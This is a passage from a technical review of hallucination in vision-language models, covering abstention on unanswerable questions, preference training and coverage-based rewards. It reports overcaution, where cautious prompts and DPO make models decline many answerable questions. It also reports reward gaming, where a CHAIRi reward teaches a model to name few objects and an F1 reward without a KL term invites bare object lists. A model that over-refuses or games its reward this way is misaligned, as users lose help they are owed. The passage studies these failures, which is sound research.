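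Many of the 99 were questions that a few crowd workers had also answered before the majority vote overruled them. The experts declined some of the others because they didn't recognise a specific object. Against the crowd's labels, the experts' abstentions have a precision of 68 percent and a recall of 57 percent, so a careful person may also have refused a question that a model is judged to have refused unnecessarily.

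Studies also differ in what they count as a refusal. Experts and GPT-4V often combined a guess with a warning, for example that a jar might contain pasta sauce but the label was not fully legible. Huh and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if any sentence in it admits failure, so the pasta sauce reply would be an abstention. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) counts a hedged guess as an attempted answer, even if the reply also contains refusal language.

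### Telling a model to be cautious

An instruction can make a model refuse without any change to its weights. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, gave three models the same questions twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that told them to avoid unsupported claims and to answer only when the evidence was clearly visible. They used 2,000 questions from each of three standard benchmarks. These are the shares of questions that the models declined, in percent, with the ordinary prompt and then the cautious one:

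| Model | VQAv2 | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 → 32 | 0 → 28 | 0 → 56 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0 → 13 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 4 |
| Phi-3-Vision | 7 → 44 | 4 → 40 | 6 → 36 |

The POPE figures probably overstate the problem, because Gupta and Chakraborty count any reply with a phrase such as "not visible" or "unclear" as a refusal. In one of their examples, Qwen3-VL answered "No" when asked whether the image contained a car, then "Not visible" under the cautious prompt, which means nearly the same thing. In another, its answer about a fork went from "Yes" to "Not visible", which does change the meaning.

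They argue that the models can still identify the answer but don't give it. To test this, they computed the average difference in Qwen3-VL's internal activations between questions it declined and questions it answered, then subtracted that difference while the model replied to the cautious prompt. On VQAv2, refusals fell from 32 to 9 percent, right answers rose from 63 to 81 percent, and wrong answers rose from 5 to 10 percent. Most of the additional answers were right, which supports their argument.

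The other benchmarks support it less. On GQA, right answers rose by 10 points and wrong ones by 13. On POPE, right answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30, about the split that guessing would produce on yes/no questions. Either Qwen3-VL was right to decline many of these questions, or the intervention also made its answers less accurate.

Instructing models to abstain from unanswerable questions also made them decline more of the blind users' questions, both unanswerable and answerable. In tests by Huh and colleagues, the instruction raised LLaVA's abstention recall from 14 to 74 percent and lowered its precision from 80 to 70 percent. These figures imply that LLaVA declined about 20 percent of the answerable questions, up from 2 percent. GPT-4V declined about a quarter of the answerable questions without the instruction and more than a third with it.

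### Recognising an unanswerable question without declining it

A model can have information about whether a question is answerable and still answer regardless. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) built a test of 300 questions, half of them unanswerable, about unedited photographs. They removed questions whose wording alone gave away whether they were answerable. They tested each model first by asking the question, then by asking whether the image was sufficient to answer it. The figures are averages in percent.

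| Models | Unanswerable questions declined (asked directly) | Answerable questions answered (asked directly) | Unanswerable questions recognised (asked to judge) | Answerable questions recognised (asked to judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open models | 11.4 | 100.0 | 78.0 | 77.2 |
| Three closed models | 16.3 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 68.4 |

When asked to judge whether a question can be answered, the models correctly label most unanswerable questions, but they hardly ever decline such questions without being asked to judge. The closed models, when asked to judge, also label almost a third of the answerable questions unanswerable.

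He and Chen found a similar gap inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Given one question of each kind, a score computed from the model's activations just before a direct answer ranks the two correctly 90 percent of the time. They suggest that ordinary training rewards answers so strongly that this signal has little effect on the reply, but they didn't test this explanation.

Their remedy, Rep2Act, trains the model to write down whether it will answer or abstain before it replies. With it, Qwen2.5-VL-3B made the right choice on 86.3 percent of the test questions, up from 56.7 percent. The gains were much smaller on questions from other sources, from 53.3 to 56.8 percent on one benchmark and from 50.6 to 55.4 percent on another, so at least part of what the model learned seems specific to the kind of question it was trained on.

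Even a justified refusal can include a hallucinated reason, which a refusal rate would not measure. He and Chen also tested LVLM-LP, a method that detects unanswerable questions, starts the reply with a fixed apology and lets the original model supply the reason. With the same 3B model, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.3 percent of the time, but only 26.0 percent of its replies were also correct in content.

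Another approach changes a model's activations without training the model. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found features that were more active when LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B correctly chose "unanswerable" and others that were more active when it answered correctly. Before the model replied, they strengthened the first kind and weakened the second.

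They compared this with methods that reject an answer when the model seems unsure of it. The results below are from UNK-VQA, a multiple-choice benchmark with an "unanswerable" option. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two, and all figures are percentages.

| Method | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 37.5 | 33.2 | 35.2 |
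| Prompt that encourages refusal | 6.1 | 93.8 | 11.5 |
| Rejection by entropy | 29.0 | 49.8 | 36.7 |
| Rejection by the model's own check | 30.4 | 48.5 | 37.3 |
| Steering without an autoencoder | 33.1 | 45.2 | 38.2 |
| Dr. No | 31.5 | 50.3 | 38.7 |

The prompt led to refusals of almost all the unanswerable questions, but accuracy on the answerable ones collapsed, which is why a study should report both columns. Dr. No loses slightly fewer right answers than the two rejection methods and declines slightly more unanswerable questions. Most of this lead remains without the autoencoder.

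MM-UPD pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version, and whether Dr. No did better than the rejection methods depended on why the second version had no answer. When the question didn't fit the image, Dr. No got both versions right in 57.6 percent of pairs, against 54.9 percent for the best rejection method. When the correct option was missing from the list, it got both right in only 30.2 percent, against 41.3 percent for the best rejection method.

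### Refusals after preference training

There is little direct evidence on how preference training changes refusals. The most relevant studies trained models specifically to refuse, so they don't show how training on pairs of captions affects refusals in models such as RLAIF-V or CHAIR-DPO. Lee's yes/no tests don't show this either, because every model had to answer "yes" or "no".

Caption pairs could reward refusal. Under CHAIR-DPO's selection rule, a response that names no objects could beat a detailed caption with one error. This should rarely matter, because training can prefer a refusal only if one appears among the sampled responses, and models seldom refuse to describe an ordinary photograph.

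The closest measurements come from Suresh and colleagues, who tested three models on 900 unanswerable questions before and after training them on 10,000 examples from the same benchmark, MoHoBench. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example replies, and three kinds of preference training: DPO and two variants that need no reference model, ORPO and SimPO. The table gives the percentage of questions each model refused. Only the second column gives results with an instruction to refuse when the image doesn't contain enough evidence.

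| Model | Untrained | Untrained, with instruction | DPO | SimPO | ORPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 40.9 | 40.4 | 20.0 | 83.9 | 87.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 65.4 | 31.1 | 27.7 | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 65.0 | 88.7 | 38.9 | 94.2 | 94.9 |

The effect of DPO ranged from 4.5 points on InternVL3-8B to 54 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The instruction alone had as much effect as DPO on InternVL3-2B and far more on InternVL3-8B. ORPO may come close to SFT because its loss includes the SFT loss.

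Some of these refusals were only partial. After DPO, up to 24 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's replies mixed refusal language with an attempt to answer. Suresh and colleagues also checked for unnecessary refusals by asking each model to describe each of the 176 test images, and no model refused. This is an easy test because nearly any photograph allows some description. A model could pass it and still decline to answer a specific question about a small object.

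Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, measured the loss of right answers directly. Their questions are about facts that a clear image doesn't contain, such as which country a landmark is in. They sampled ten answers per question from the model and counted the question as known if at least seven were right. Their preference pairs favored the right answer over "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" over the model's own wrong answer for unknown ones.

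The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with SFT first, then with DPO, ORPO or another variant called CPO. The test had 3,000 questions, 40 percent of them unknown, and no instruction to refuse. Both columns are percentages of all questions.

| Training | Right answers | Justified refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 1.8 |
| SFT | 34.4 | 32.7 |
| SFT, then DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 |
| SFT, then CPO | 44.4 | 13.9 |
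| SFT, then ORPO | 45.9 | 14.1 |

SFT reduced the model's right answers by a quarter. All three kinds of preference training recovered most or all of the lost answers, but also removed more than half of the justified refusals. DPO removed the most, and the model then declined only about one in seven of the unknown questions. This may be because the same refusal text appears in every pair and is the rejected response in about 60 percent of them, so lowering its probability everywhere reduces the loss on most pairs.

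Song and colleagues add the two columns to get a "truthful rate", which is highest for SFT, at 67.1 percent compared with 60.0 percent for ORPO. A justified refusal counts as much as a right answer in this rate. A user who mostly asks questions the model can answer would be better off with the DPO version.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested successive stages of Tülu 3, a text-only language model with published intermediate versions. Abstention recall and accuracy on answerable questions tended to improve through SFT and general-purpose DPO. Recall then fell after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, so later training can reverse earlier gains in abstention.

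*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward aimed at reducing hallucination rather than with preference pairs. The model had rarely declined questions before training. Afterwards it declined 55.2 percent of those in PopQA, a set of factual questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3 to 40.2 percent, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 22 to about 18 percent.

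## What happens to general multimodal ability

Preference training against hallucination adjusts the same weights that a model uses to read signs, interpret charts and solve maths problems. Researchers therefore often run general benchmarks before and after training to look for side effects. Most of these benchmarks require only a one-word or one-letter answer, so a model can keep its scores while its descriptions lose detail.

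### What the general benchmarks test

| Benchmark | Task | Form of answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME | Check simple claims about objects, counts, colours or positions, with a smaller part on common sense, arithmetic, translation and code | Yes or no | 2,374 |
| MMBench | Recognise, locate and reason about things in an image, across 20 abilities | Multiple choice | about 3,000 |
| MMMU | Solve university-level exam problems that include diagrams, charts or photographs | Mostly multiple choice | about 11,500 |
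| MMStar | Answer questions in six areas, from coarse perception to mathematics | Multiple choice | 1,500 |
| MM-Vet | Combine skills, for example reading prices and adding them up | Free text that a language model grades | 218 |
| LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) | Converse about, describe and reason about 24 images | Free text that a language model grades | 60 |

MME has two questions per image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and its perception part has a maximum score of 2,000. MMStar contains questions from MMBench, MMMU and other benchmarks, excluding those that models could answer without the image.

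Only MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench require free-text answers, in which missing content could lower the score, but they are also by far the smallest benchmarks. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) estimate the standard error of a score at about 3 points on MM-Vet and 6 on LLaVA-Bench. Under their significance test, a model could lose about 6 points on MM-Vet or 12 on LLaVA-Bench without the loss being significant.

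### Why multiple-choice scores can stay stable

Preference training could make a model leave objects out of its descriptions without changing its multiple-choice answers. Suppose an image shows a bicycle parked on a street, and a question about it has the options bicycle, motorcycle, car and bus. The model only has to rank these options, and it gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If training makes all four words four times less likely, the bicycle is still three times as likely as the motorcycle, so the answer stays the same. In a description, the model can also continue the text in other ways or end it, so the same change could make it leave out the bicycle. Models also usually answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, and training on descriptions may hardly affect the choice between letters.

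Multiple-choice questions also lack a cautious option like the "no" in yes/no questions. This may be why RLAIF-V lost 3 to 6 points of accuracy on POPE by answering "no" more often, but shows no loss on MMStar. Lee ran MMStar on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answered 32.9 percent of the questions correctly, and on four preference-trained versions of it. Changes below are in percentage points. The last two columns show the largest loss within the 95 percent interval, first as a number of questions and then as a share of the base model's lead over random guessing.

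| Model | Change in recall (COCO) | Change on MMStar | Largest loss (questions) | Largest loss (share of lead) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | −12.1 | +0.73 (−1.20 to 2.73) | 18 | 15% |
| CHAIR-DPO | −15.4 | −0.20 (−1.07 to 0.67) | 16 | 14% |
| CSR | −14.5 | +0.07 (−0.67 to 0.87) | 10 | 8% |
| HA-DPO | −4.3 | 0.00 (−1.40 to 1.47) | 21 | 18% |

None of the four changes on MMStar is significant, and none of the models is likely to have lost more than 1.4 points. But guessing among four options gives about 25 percent, and the base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, scores only 7.9 points above that. A loss of 1.4 points would be nearly a fifth of this margin. Because the base model scores so close to chance, even severe damage to its abilities would lower its score by only a few points.

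Lee found a significant change only for POVID, which scored 1.33 points above the base model (0.07 to 2.73). Lee tested five models without correcting for multiple comparisons, so this gain could easily be due to chance.

### Training on phrases instead of whole responses

Sarkar and colleagues designed data-augmented phrase-level alignment (DPA) to reduce hallucination without harming other abilities. They call the resulting models HALVA. The training pairs come from Visual Genome, a public collection of 108,000 photographs with descriptions of many regions in each:

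1. Google's Gemini Vision Pro writes a correct response from the image and its region descriptions, with an instruction not to add any new information.
2. Gemini then rewrites this response without seeing the image and replaces the objects with wrong ones. In some cases it chooses from a list of objects that often occur together with the original, and in others it picks something of a similar type.
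3. For a small set of yes/no questions, the program simply reverses the answer.

In one example, "A young man in a white shirt" becomes "A young woman in a black dress". The full set has about 21,500 pairs, averaging 49 words and eight altered phrases. Because each wrong phrase replaces a correct one, both responses name about the same number of things. This avoids the problem with pairs like CHAIR-DPO's, where the rejected caption can contain real objects that the preferred one omits.

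Some of the altered phrases are still true. In one published pair, a man snowboarding down a slope becomes a person snowboarding down a hill. In another, "boys" becomes "children", although other changes make that response false as a whole. Such replacements teach the model to prefer specific words over vague ones, which is useful, though the method was designed for something else.

The loss compares each altered phrase with the correct phrase it replaced. Let $P_i^c$ be the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th correct phrase, and $P_i^h$ the probability that it gives to the wrong one. Each is the product of the probabilities of the phrase's tokens, given the image, the instruction and the preceding text of the same response. With $N$ altered phrases, the alignment loss is

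$$\mathcal{L}_a=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log\frac{P_i^c}{P_i^c+P_i^h}$$

The fraction equals $\sigma(\log P_i^c-\log P_i^h)$, so the loss has the same logistic form as DPO but applies it to one phrase at a time. If the model assigns "white shirt" a probability of 0.2 and "black dress" 0.05, the fraction is 0.8 and the loss is 0.22. The loss doesn't include the EOS token or any words outside the altered phrases.

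A second term keeps the model close to its starting point. It measures the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, at each token of a reference text $t$ with input $x_r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_d=\sum_j\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x_r,t_{<j})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x_r,t_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x_r,t_{<j})}$$

The published code uses this version, which sums over the whole vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. The formula in the paper includes only the token that comes next in the reference text. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_a+\alpha\mathcal{L}_d$, where $\alpha$ is 0.4 for the 7B model.

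The KL term also discourages the model from stopping earlier or later than the reference model would. If the reference model gives the EOS token a probability of 0.2 at the end of a sentence and training raises this to 0.3, the term grows by about 0.03 at that position. DPO uses the reference model only to compute the log-probability of each whole response, so a change at one token can offset a change at another.

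Sarkar and colleagues expect this design to harm general ability less because hallucinations are usually confined to a few words, while a sequence-level loss such as DPO's penalises every token of the rejected response. They argue that penalising every token gives a coarse, noisy signal that pulls the model away from its original state and weakens its other abilities.

With $\alpha$ lowered to 0.01, one caption repeated endlessly about a white house and a pink house. Another left out a man's tie and a girl's dress, which the model had mentioned at the normal setting. These are only two examples, but the second suggests that a weaker KL term can reduce detail even when the pairs are balanced.

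LLaVA-1.5-7B was also trained on the pairs with HA-DPO's sequence-level loss, to test whether the pairs alone explain HALVA's results. MME-Hall, the part of MME that covers the existence, number, position and colour of objects, has a maximum score of 800.

| Model | CHAIRi (COCO) | MME-Hall | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 15.4% | 648.3 | 1510.7 |
| HA-DPO | 11.0% | 618.3 | 1502.6 |
| HA-DPO with DPA's pairs | 14.6% | 631.7 | 1508.9 |
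| HALVA | 11.7% | 665.0 | 1527.0 |

With DPA's pairs, the sequence-level loss hardly reduced hallucination in captions, so HALVA's gains don't come from the pairs alone. HALVA differs from the model trained this way in both the phrase-level loss and the KL term, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It also gives little evidence about damage to general ability, because all four MME scores are within 25 points of each other and, by the paper's test, a difference needs to be about 36 points to be significant.

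### HALVA's general scores and coverage

The next table includes two more short-answer benchmarks. VQAv2 has everyday questions about photographs, and TextVQA has questions that require reading text in the image. VILA-1.5-13B is a larger and newer base model than LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Model | VQAv2 | TextVQA | MME | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.5 | 58.3 | 1510.7 | 31.1 | 65.4 |
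| HA-DPO | 77.6 | 56.7 | 1502.6 | 30.7 | 66.2 |
| Selective EOS supervision | 77.6 | 55.2 | 1424.4 | 31.4 | 65.8 |
| HALVA | 78.5 | 58.2 | 1527.0 | 32.1 | 67.2 |
| VILA-1.5-13B | 82.8 | 65.0 | 1569.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 |
| HALVA (from VILA) | 82.8 | 64.8 | 1575.7 | 44.3 | 82.4 |

By the paper's test, HA-DPO is significantly worse than the base model on VQAv2 and TextVQA, and selective EOS supervision is significantly worse on both and on MME. None of HALVA's changes is significant, including its gains. The test is rough. It is too lenient because it counts the sampling error of only one of the two models, and too strict because it ignores that both models answered the same questions. HA-DPO's loss on TextVQA exceeds the threshold for significance by only 0.1 points. The losses on VQAv2 are more certain because the VQAv2 test set has 107,394 questions.

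HA-DPO lowered scores by 0.9 points on VQAv2 and 1.6 on TextVQA, while Lee found no change on MMStar. These results are compatible because MMStar has only 1,500 questions, too few to reliably detect a one-point loss.

Selective EOS supervision lost the most, although it was designed only to change when captions end. Yue and colleagues trained the model on detailed captions alone, which may have weakened its short answers. HALVA has an advantage here that comes from its KL term and has little to do with phrases. The reference text for that term comes from LLaVA's original instruction data, which includes questions from VQAv2, so the term holds the model to its earlier behaviour on the kind of question that several of these benchmarks contain. Adding such a term to DPO might preserve much of the same ability.

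HALVA also kept its coverage on AMBER. The scores below are percentages, before and after training.

| Base model | CHAIR | Cover | Hal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8 → 6.6 | 51.0 → 53.0 | 36.4 → 32.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.6 → 6.4 | 51.9 → 52.6 | 30.5 → 30.4 |
| VILA-1.5-13B | 9.9 → 9.1 | 63.3 → 63.9 | 56.1 → 54.2 |

HALVA's gain in Cover on LLaVA-1.5-7B may be smaller than 2 points. Sarkar and colleagues copied the base model's scores from the original AMBER paper, but Compagnoni and colleagues measured its Cover at 51.7 percent and Lee measured it at 51.8. Against those figures, the gain is about 1.2 points. HALVA still reduces hallucination without lowering Cover, so early stopping can't explain the improvement.

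That improvement is modest. HALVA lowered the 7B model's CHAIR by 1.2 points, while RLAIF-V lowered it by about 4.5 in Lee's tests. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the descriptions hardly changed, possibly because, as with POVID, the model would rarely have written the altered phrases itself. For example, "black dress" follows "A young woman in a", which already contains an error, and a detailed description in the training set has 11 altered phrases on average.

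HALVA's largest gains are on yes/no questions. The 7B model's F1 on AMBER's yes/no questions rose from 74.7 to 83.4 percent, but a version trained without yes/no pairs scored only 74.1. Nearly all of this gain therefore depends on the about 1,500 yes/no pairs in the training data. On POPE, the standard 7B model's F1 fell from 85.9 to 84.8 percent. The paper also lists 87.1, but for a separate model with $\alpha$ at 0.005, half the value that led to the repeated houses and the missing clothes.

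The evidence on description length and detail is also mixed. Sarkar and colleagues write that HALVA keeps its base model's caption length, which is true of the two larger models. But the 7B model's captions on COCO images shrank from 100.6 to 92.2 words, and the paper doesn't report recall on those images. GPT-4o-mini rated 100 of HALVA's AMBER descriptions about as detailed as the base model's (8.35 against 8.37 out of 10), but it had only the text, so it could not distinguish true details from invented ones.

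### Preserved on Qwen2-VL, reduced on LLaVA

*When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) addresses hallucinations that come from the question itself. For example, a model asked about the colour of a chair often invents a chair when the image has none. On HalluScope, the benchmark built for the paper, LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected the false premise in only about 6 percent of such questions, although it recognised about 95 percent of the objects that were present.

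Their method, HalluVL-DPO, trains on 20,000 preference pairs for generated images. To produce the responses, the researchers gave the model a true or a false hint about which objects are present. They noticed that giving a hint for only one response in a pair could teach the model to write very short or very long descriptions. For two thirds of the description pairs, they therefore either gave hints for both responses or replaced a sentence in a finished description with a false one and had the model continue from there. The other third still used a hint for only one response. A weighted version multiplies each pair's DPO loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how clearly the two responses differ, as rated by a language model.

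The paper states that HalluVL-DPO preserves or improves visual ability. Its results support this for Qwen2-VL-7B, a newer model from 2024, but not for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table also shows Antidote, another DPO method, with its original settings and with settings from Khayatan and colleagues' own search. ScienceQA contains multiple-choice school science questions. The last two columns are percentages from CP-Bench, which tests whether a model accepts true premises and rejects false ones.

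| Model | MME (perception) | ScienceQA | MM-Vet | True premises accepted | False premises rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1493 | 65.5 | 38.0 | 100.0 | 0.5 |
| + Antidote, original settings | 1423 | 64.6 | 35.3 | 90.3 | 27.7 |
| + Antidote, new settings | 1220 | 63.4 | 31.8 | 70.5 | 78.5 |
| + HalluVL-DPO | 1360 | 62.7 | 34.5 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
| + HalluVL-DPO, weighted | 1315 | 63.0 | 35.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
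| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1702 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 88.0 | 19.2 |
| + HalluVL-DPO | 1697 | 82.2 | 65.7 | 75.3 | 63.4 |
| + HalluVL-DPO, weighted | 1691 | 81.4 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 75.0 |

HalluVL-DPO lowered LLaVA's MME score by 133 points, and the weighted version lowered it by 178. Both losses are several times the 36 points that Sarkar and colleagues' test requires. The 3.5-point drop on MM-Vet is too small to be conclusive with only 218 questions. The base model's MM-Vet score differs from the one Sarkar and colleagues report, probably in part because a different language model graded the answers. Some of the loss on MME may reflect a shift towards answering "no" rather than weaker perception. On HalluScope, the trained LLaVA confirmed 87 percent of the objects that were present, down from 95 percent, but it became better at denying absent ones.

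By contrast, Qwen2-VL-7B's general scores changed little, possibly because training had less of its behaviour to change. Before training, it already rejected 58 percent of the false premises on HalluScope, roughly ten times LLaVA's rate.

But even on Qwen2-VL-7B, the weighted version is less helpful in a way that the general benchmarks don't show. When asked about objects that are in the image, it wrongly says they aren't there 30 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. It does get better at telling these questions from ones about absent objects, since its average accuracy over both kinds rose from 54 to 72 percent. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often users ask about absent objects, which most people probably seldom do.

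Khayatan and colleagues also report large drops in CHAIR but don't report recall. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the unweighted version lowered CHAIRs from 37.8 to 23.4 percent, but CHAIRi only from 6.6 to 5.9 percent. Far fewer captions contained an error, but each object mentioned was almost as likely to be wrong, so the captions probably mentioned fewer objects. The stable scores on MME, ScienceQA and MM-Vet don't rule this out.

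### Six methods that need no training

*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, which linked lower hallucination to lower coverage for six methods that work during generation, also tested them on MMStar. VCD and M3ID are contrastive decoding methods, AGLA and CAAC adjust the model's attention to the image, and CEI and AFTER change its internal activations. These are the changes relative to each base model, in percentage points:

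| Method | LLaVA-NeXT: recall | LLaVA-NeXT: MMStar | LLaVA-1.5: recall | LLaVA-1.5: MMStar | InstructBLIP: recall | InstructBLIP: MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | +5.2 | +1.6 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | −3.5 |
| M3ID | +0.5 | −0.1 | +2.6 | +0.5 | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| CAAC | +0.1 | −0.1 | −5.2 | −0.3 | −2.9 | −2.1 |
| CEI | −0.2 | +0.1 | −11.0 | −1.4 | −6.5 | −3.7 |
| AGLA | −5.3 | −0.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | −3.3 | +1.8 |
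| AFTER | −1.8 | −0.5 | −3.1 | −0.4 | −6.3 | +1.1 |

The paper's correlation of 0.73 between CHAIRs and recall comes from LLaVA-NeXT alone and uses seven points, one for the base model and one for each method. If the points were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.96. Without VCD, the correlation drops to 0.47. The same calculation supports the pattern better for the other two models, giving 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 for InstructBLIP.

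The paper also claims that no method achieved both fewer errors and higher coverage on LLaVA-NeXT, and in the same paragraph it says that CAAC and CEI preserved recall while reducing hallucination. CAAC's results contradict the first claim if it is taken literally, because CHAIRs fell from 33.0 to 30.0 percent and recall rose from 64.7 to 64.8 percent. A recall gain of 0.1 points on 500 images is negligible, but fewer errors at the same recall are still an improvement. CEI came close to this result, with a CHAIRs of 30.6 percent and a recall of 64.5 percent, although its CHAIRi rose from 9.1 to 9.8 percent.

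Neither method did this consistently, because both lost recall on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* notes a clearer exception in its appendix, on AMBER, where AFTER lowered LLaVA-1.5's Hal from 31.3 to 30.3 percent and raised its Cover from 48.7 to 51.4 percent.

On MMStar, 13 of the 18 combinations of method and model scored below their base model, and no method improved more than one of the three models. Only the losses of 3.5 and 3.7 points on InstructBLIP are clearly larger than chance could produce on 1,500 questions.

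The results for individual areas are even less reliable, because each area has only 250 questions. The paper reports that AGLA raised LLaVA-1.5's mathematics score from 19.6 to 26.0 percent, which only reaches the level of guessing. Its science and technology score fell from 25.2 to 14.8 percent, well below guessing, which suggests a change in how the model picks or formats its answers rather than lost knowledge of science. AGLA's default settings also draw tokens at random for some models, while the base models used greedy decoding.

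Fine-grained perception declined most consistently. Scores fell in 14 of the 18 combinations, and the average change across all 18 was a drop of 1.5 points. All the combinations use the same 250 questions, so this is weaker evidence than 18 independent tests would be. But cautious captions tend to omit small visual details, so this is the most relevant part of MMStar for checking whether a method has made a model's output less detailed.

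The table also shows that MMStar predicts coverage poorly. CEI lowered LLaVA-1.5's recall by 11 points but its MMStar score by only 1.4. AFTER lowered InstructBLIP's recall by more than 6 points, while its MMStar score rose. VCD lowered InstructBLIP's recall by less than a point and its MMStar score by 3.5.

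## Training for correct detail

Stable scores on general benchmarks don't guarantee detailed descriptions, so developers who want to keep the detail have to train for it. Most methods for this use reinforcement learning. The model writes captions, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring captions more likely. If the score rises with each real object or fact included, a caption that leaves one out scores lower.

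### Adding coverage to the reward

The simplest such reward adds a coverage term to a faithfulness term. Let $P$ be the share of a caption's objects that are correct and $C$ the share of the true objects that it names. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much coverage counts:

$$R=P+\lambda C$$

The main alternative is F1, the harmonic mean of $P$ and $C$, which needs no weight.

The earlier street photograph has eight true objects. Caption A named three objects, all real, and caption B named seven, six of them real. CHAIR-DPO's selection rule prefers caption A because it has the lower CHAIRi. The table adds a third caption that lists all 80 COCO categories.

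| | $P$ | $C$ | $R$ with $\lambda=0.2$ | $R$ with $\lambda=1$ | $R$ with $\lambda=4$ | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption A | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.08 | 1.38 | 2.50 | 0.55 |
| Caption B | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.01 | 1.61 | 3.86 | 0.80 |
| List of 80 categories | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 4.10 | 0.18 |

F1 reverses the CHAIRi ranking and puts caption B first. The weighted sum does so only if $\lambda$ is between about 0.4 and 3. Below that range the short caption still ranks first, and above it the list does. F1 scores both extremes low because it is low whenever precision or recall is low. It still rewards some guessing. At an F1 of 0.6, for example, a model raises its score by naming an object that is only 35 percent likely to be there.

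The choice of reward affects both hallucinations and omissions. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) tests rewards in which a judge gives the whole caption one score against rewards that compare captions claim by claim. The single score quickly reduced hallucinations, but the captions became much shorter and left out many more facts. A claim-level reward that measured each caption against a reference kept omissions low and captions long. Another claim-level reward, which counted only the model's own errors, steadily reduced hallucinations without a large rise in omissions.

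### Rewarding object F1

Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, use F1 directly as the reward. They trained InstructBLIP in four repeated steps:

1. The model writes a caption for a COCO image.
2. A program compares the objects in the caption with COCO's annotations and computes F1. The model receives this reward only when the caption is complete.
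3. At every token, the program subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the original model.
4. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes a token more likely if the reward after it was higher than predicted, and less likely if it was lower. It also limits how far each update can move the model.

Apart from a small discount for later tokens, the total reward for a caption $y$ is

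$$F_1(y)-\kappa\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Without this term, Nguyen and colleagues warn, the model could maximise F1 by writing a bare list of objects. The penalty also gives the model feedback throughout the caption instead of only at the end.

Training adjusts only 20 vectors, which are placed in front of the instruction and work like a prompt written in numbers, and a small layer that predicts the reward. The image encoder and the language model stay frozen.

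To test the coverage term, they also trained a version with one minus CHAIRi as its reward. The COCO results are percentages, and F1 is calculated from the precision and recall columns beside it.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 | CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (InstructBLIP) | 72.9 | 71.3 | 72.1 | 60.9 |
| One minus CHAIRi | 93.7 | 20.6 | 33.8 | 14.4 |
| F1 | 93.2 | 70.2 | 80.1 | 17.8 |

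With the CHAIRi reward, the model learned to name very few objects, and recall fell by 51 points. The F1 reward gave almost the same precision, but recall fell by only 1 point. Ending the output earlier can explain very little of the gain in precision, because the base model would hardly have to stop earlier to match the trained model's recall. Hand-written prompts that warned the model about hallucination did much worse, because they lowered CHAIRi only from 25.8 to 20.9 percent, while recall fell from 71.3 to 63.1 percent.

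InstructBLIP's original weights all stayed frozen, so the model must already have had most of the information it needed to avoid these errors. Some of that information may be about language, such as which words are often wrong, so only a test with swapped images could show how much of the gain comes from the image.

The evidence at equal coverage comes only from this one model on COCO. The method also lowered LLaVA's CHAIRi from 22.5 to 7.7 percent and, on Visual Genome, lowered a similar score for InstructBLIP from 22.3 to 15.6 percent, but the paper doesn't report coverage for either. Each result also comes from a single training run.

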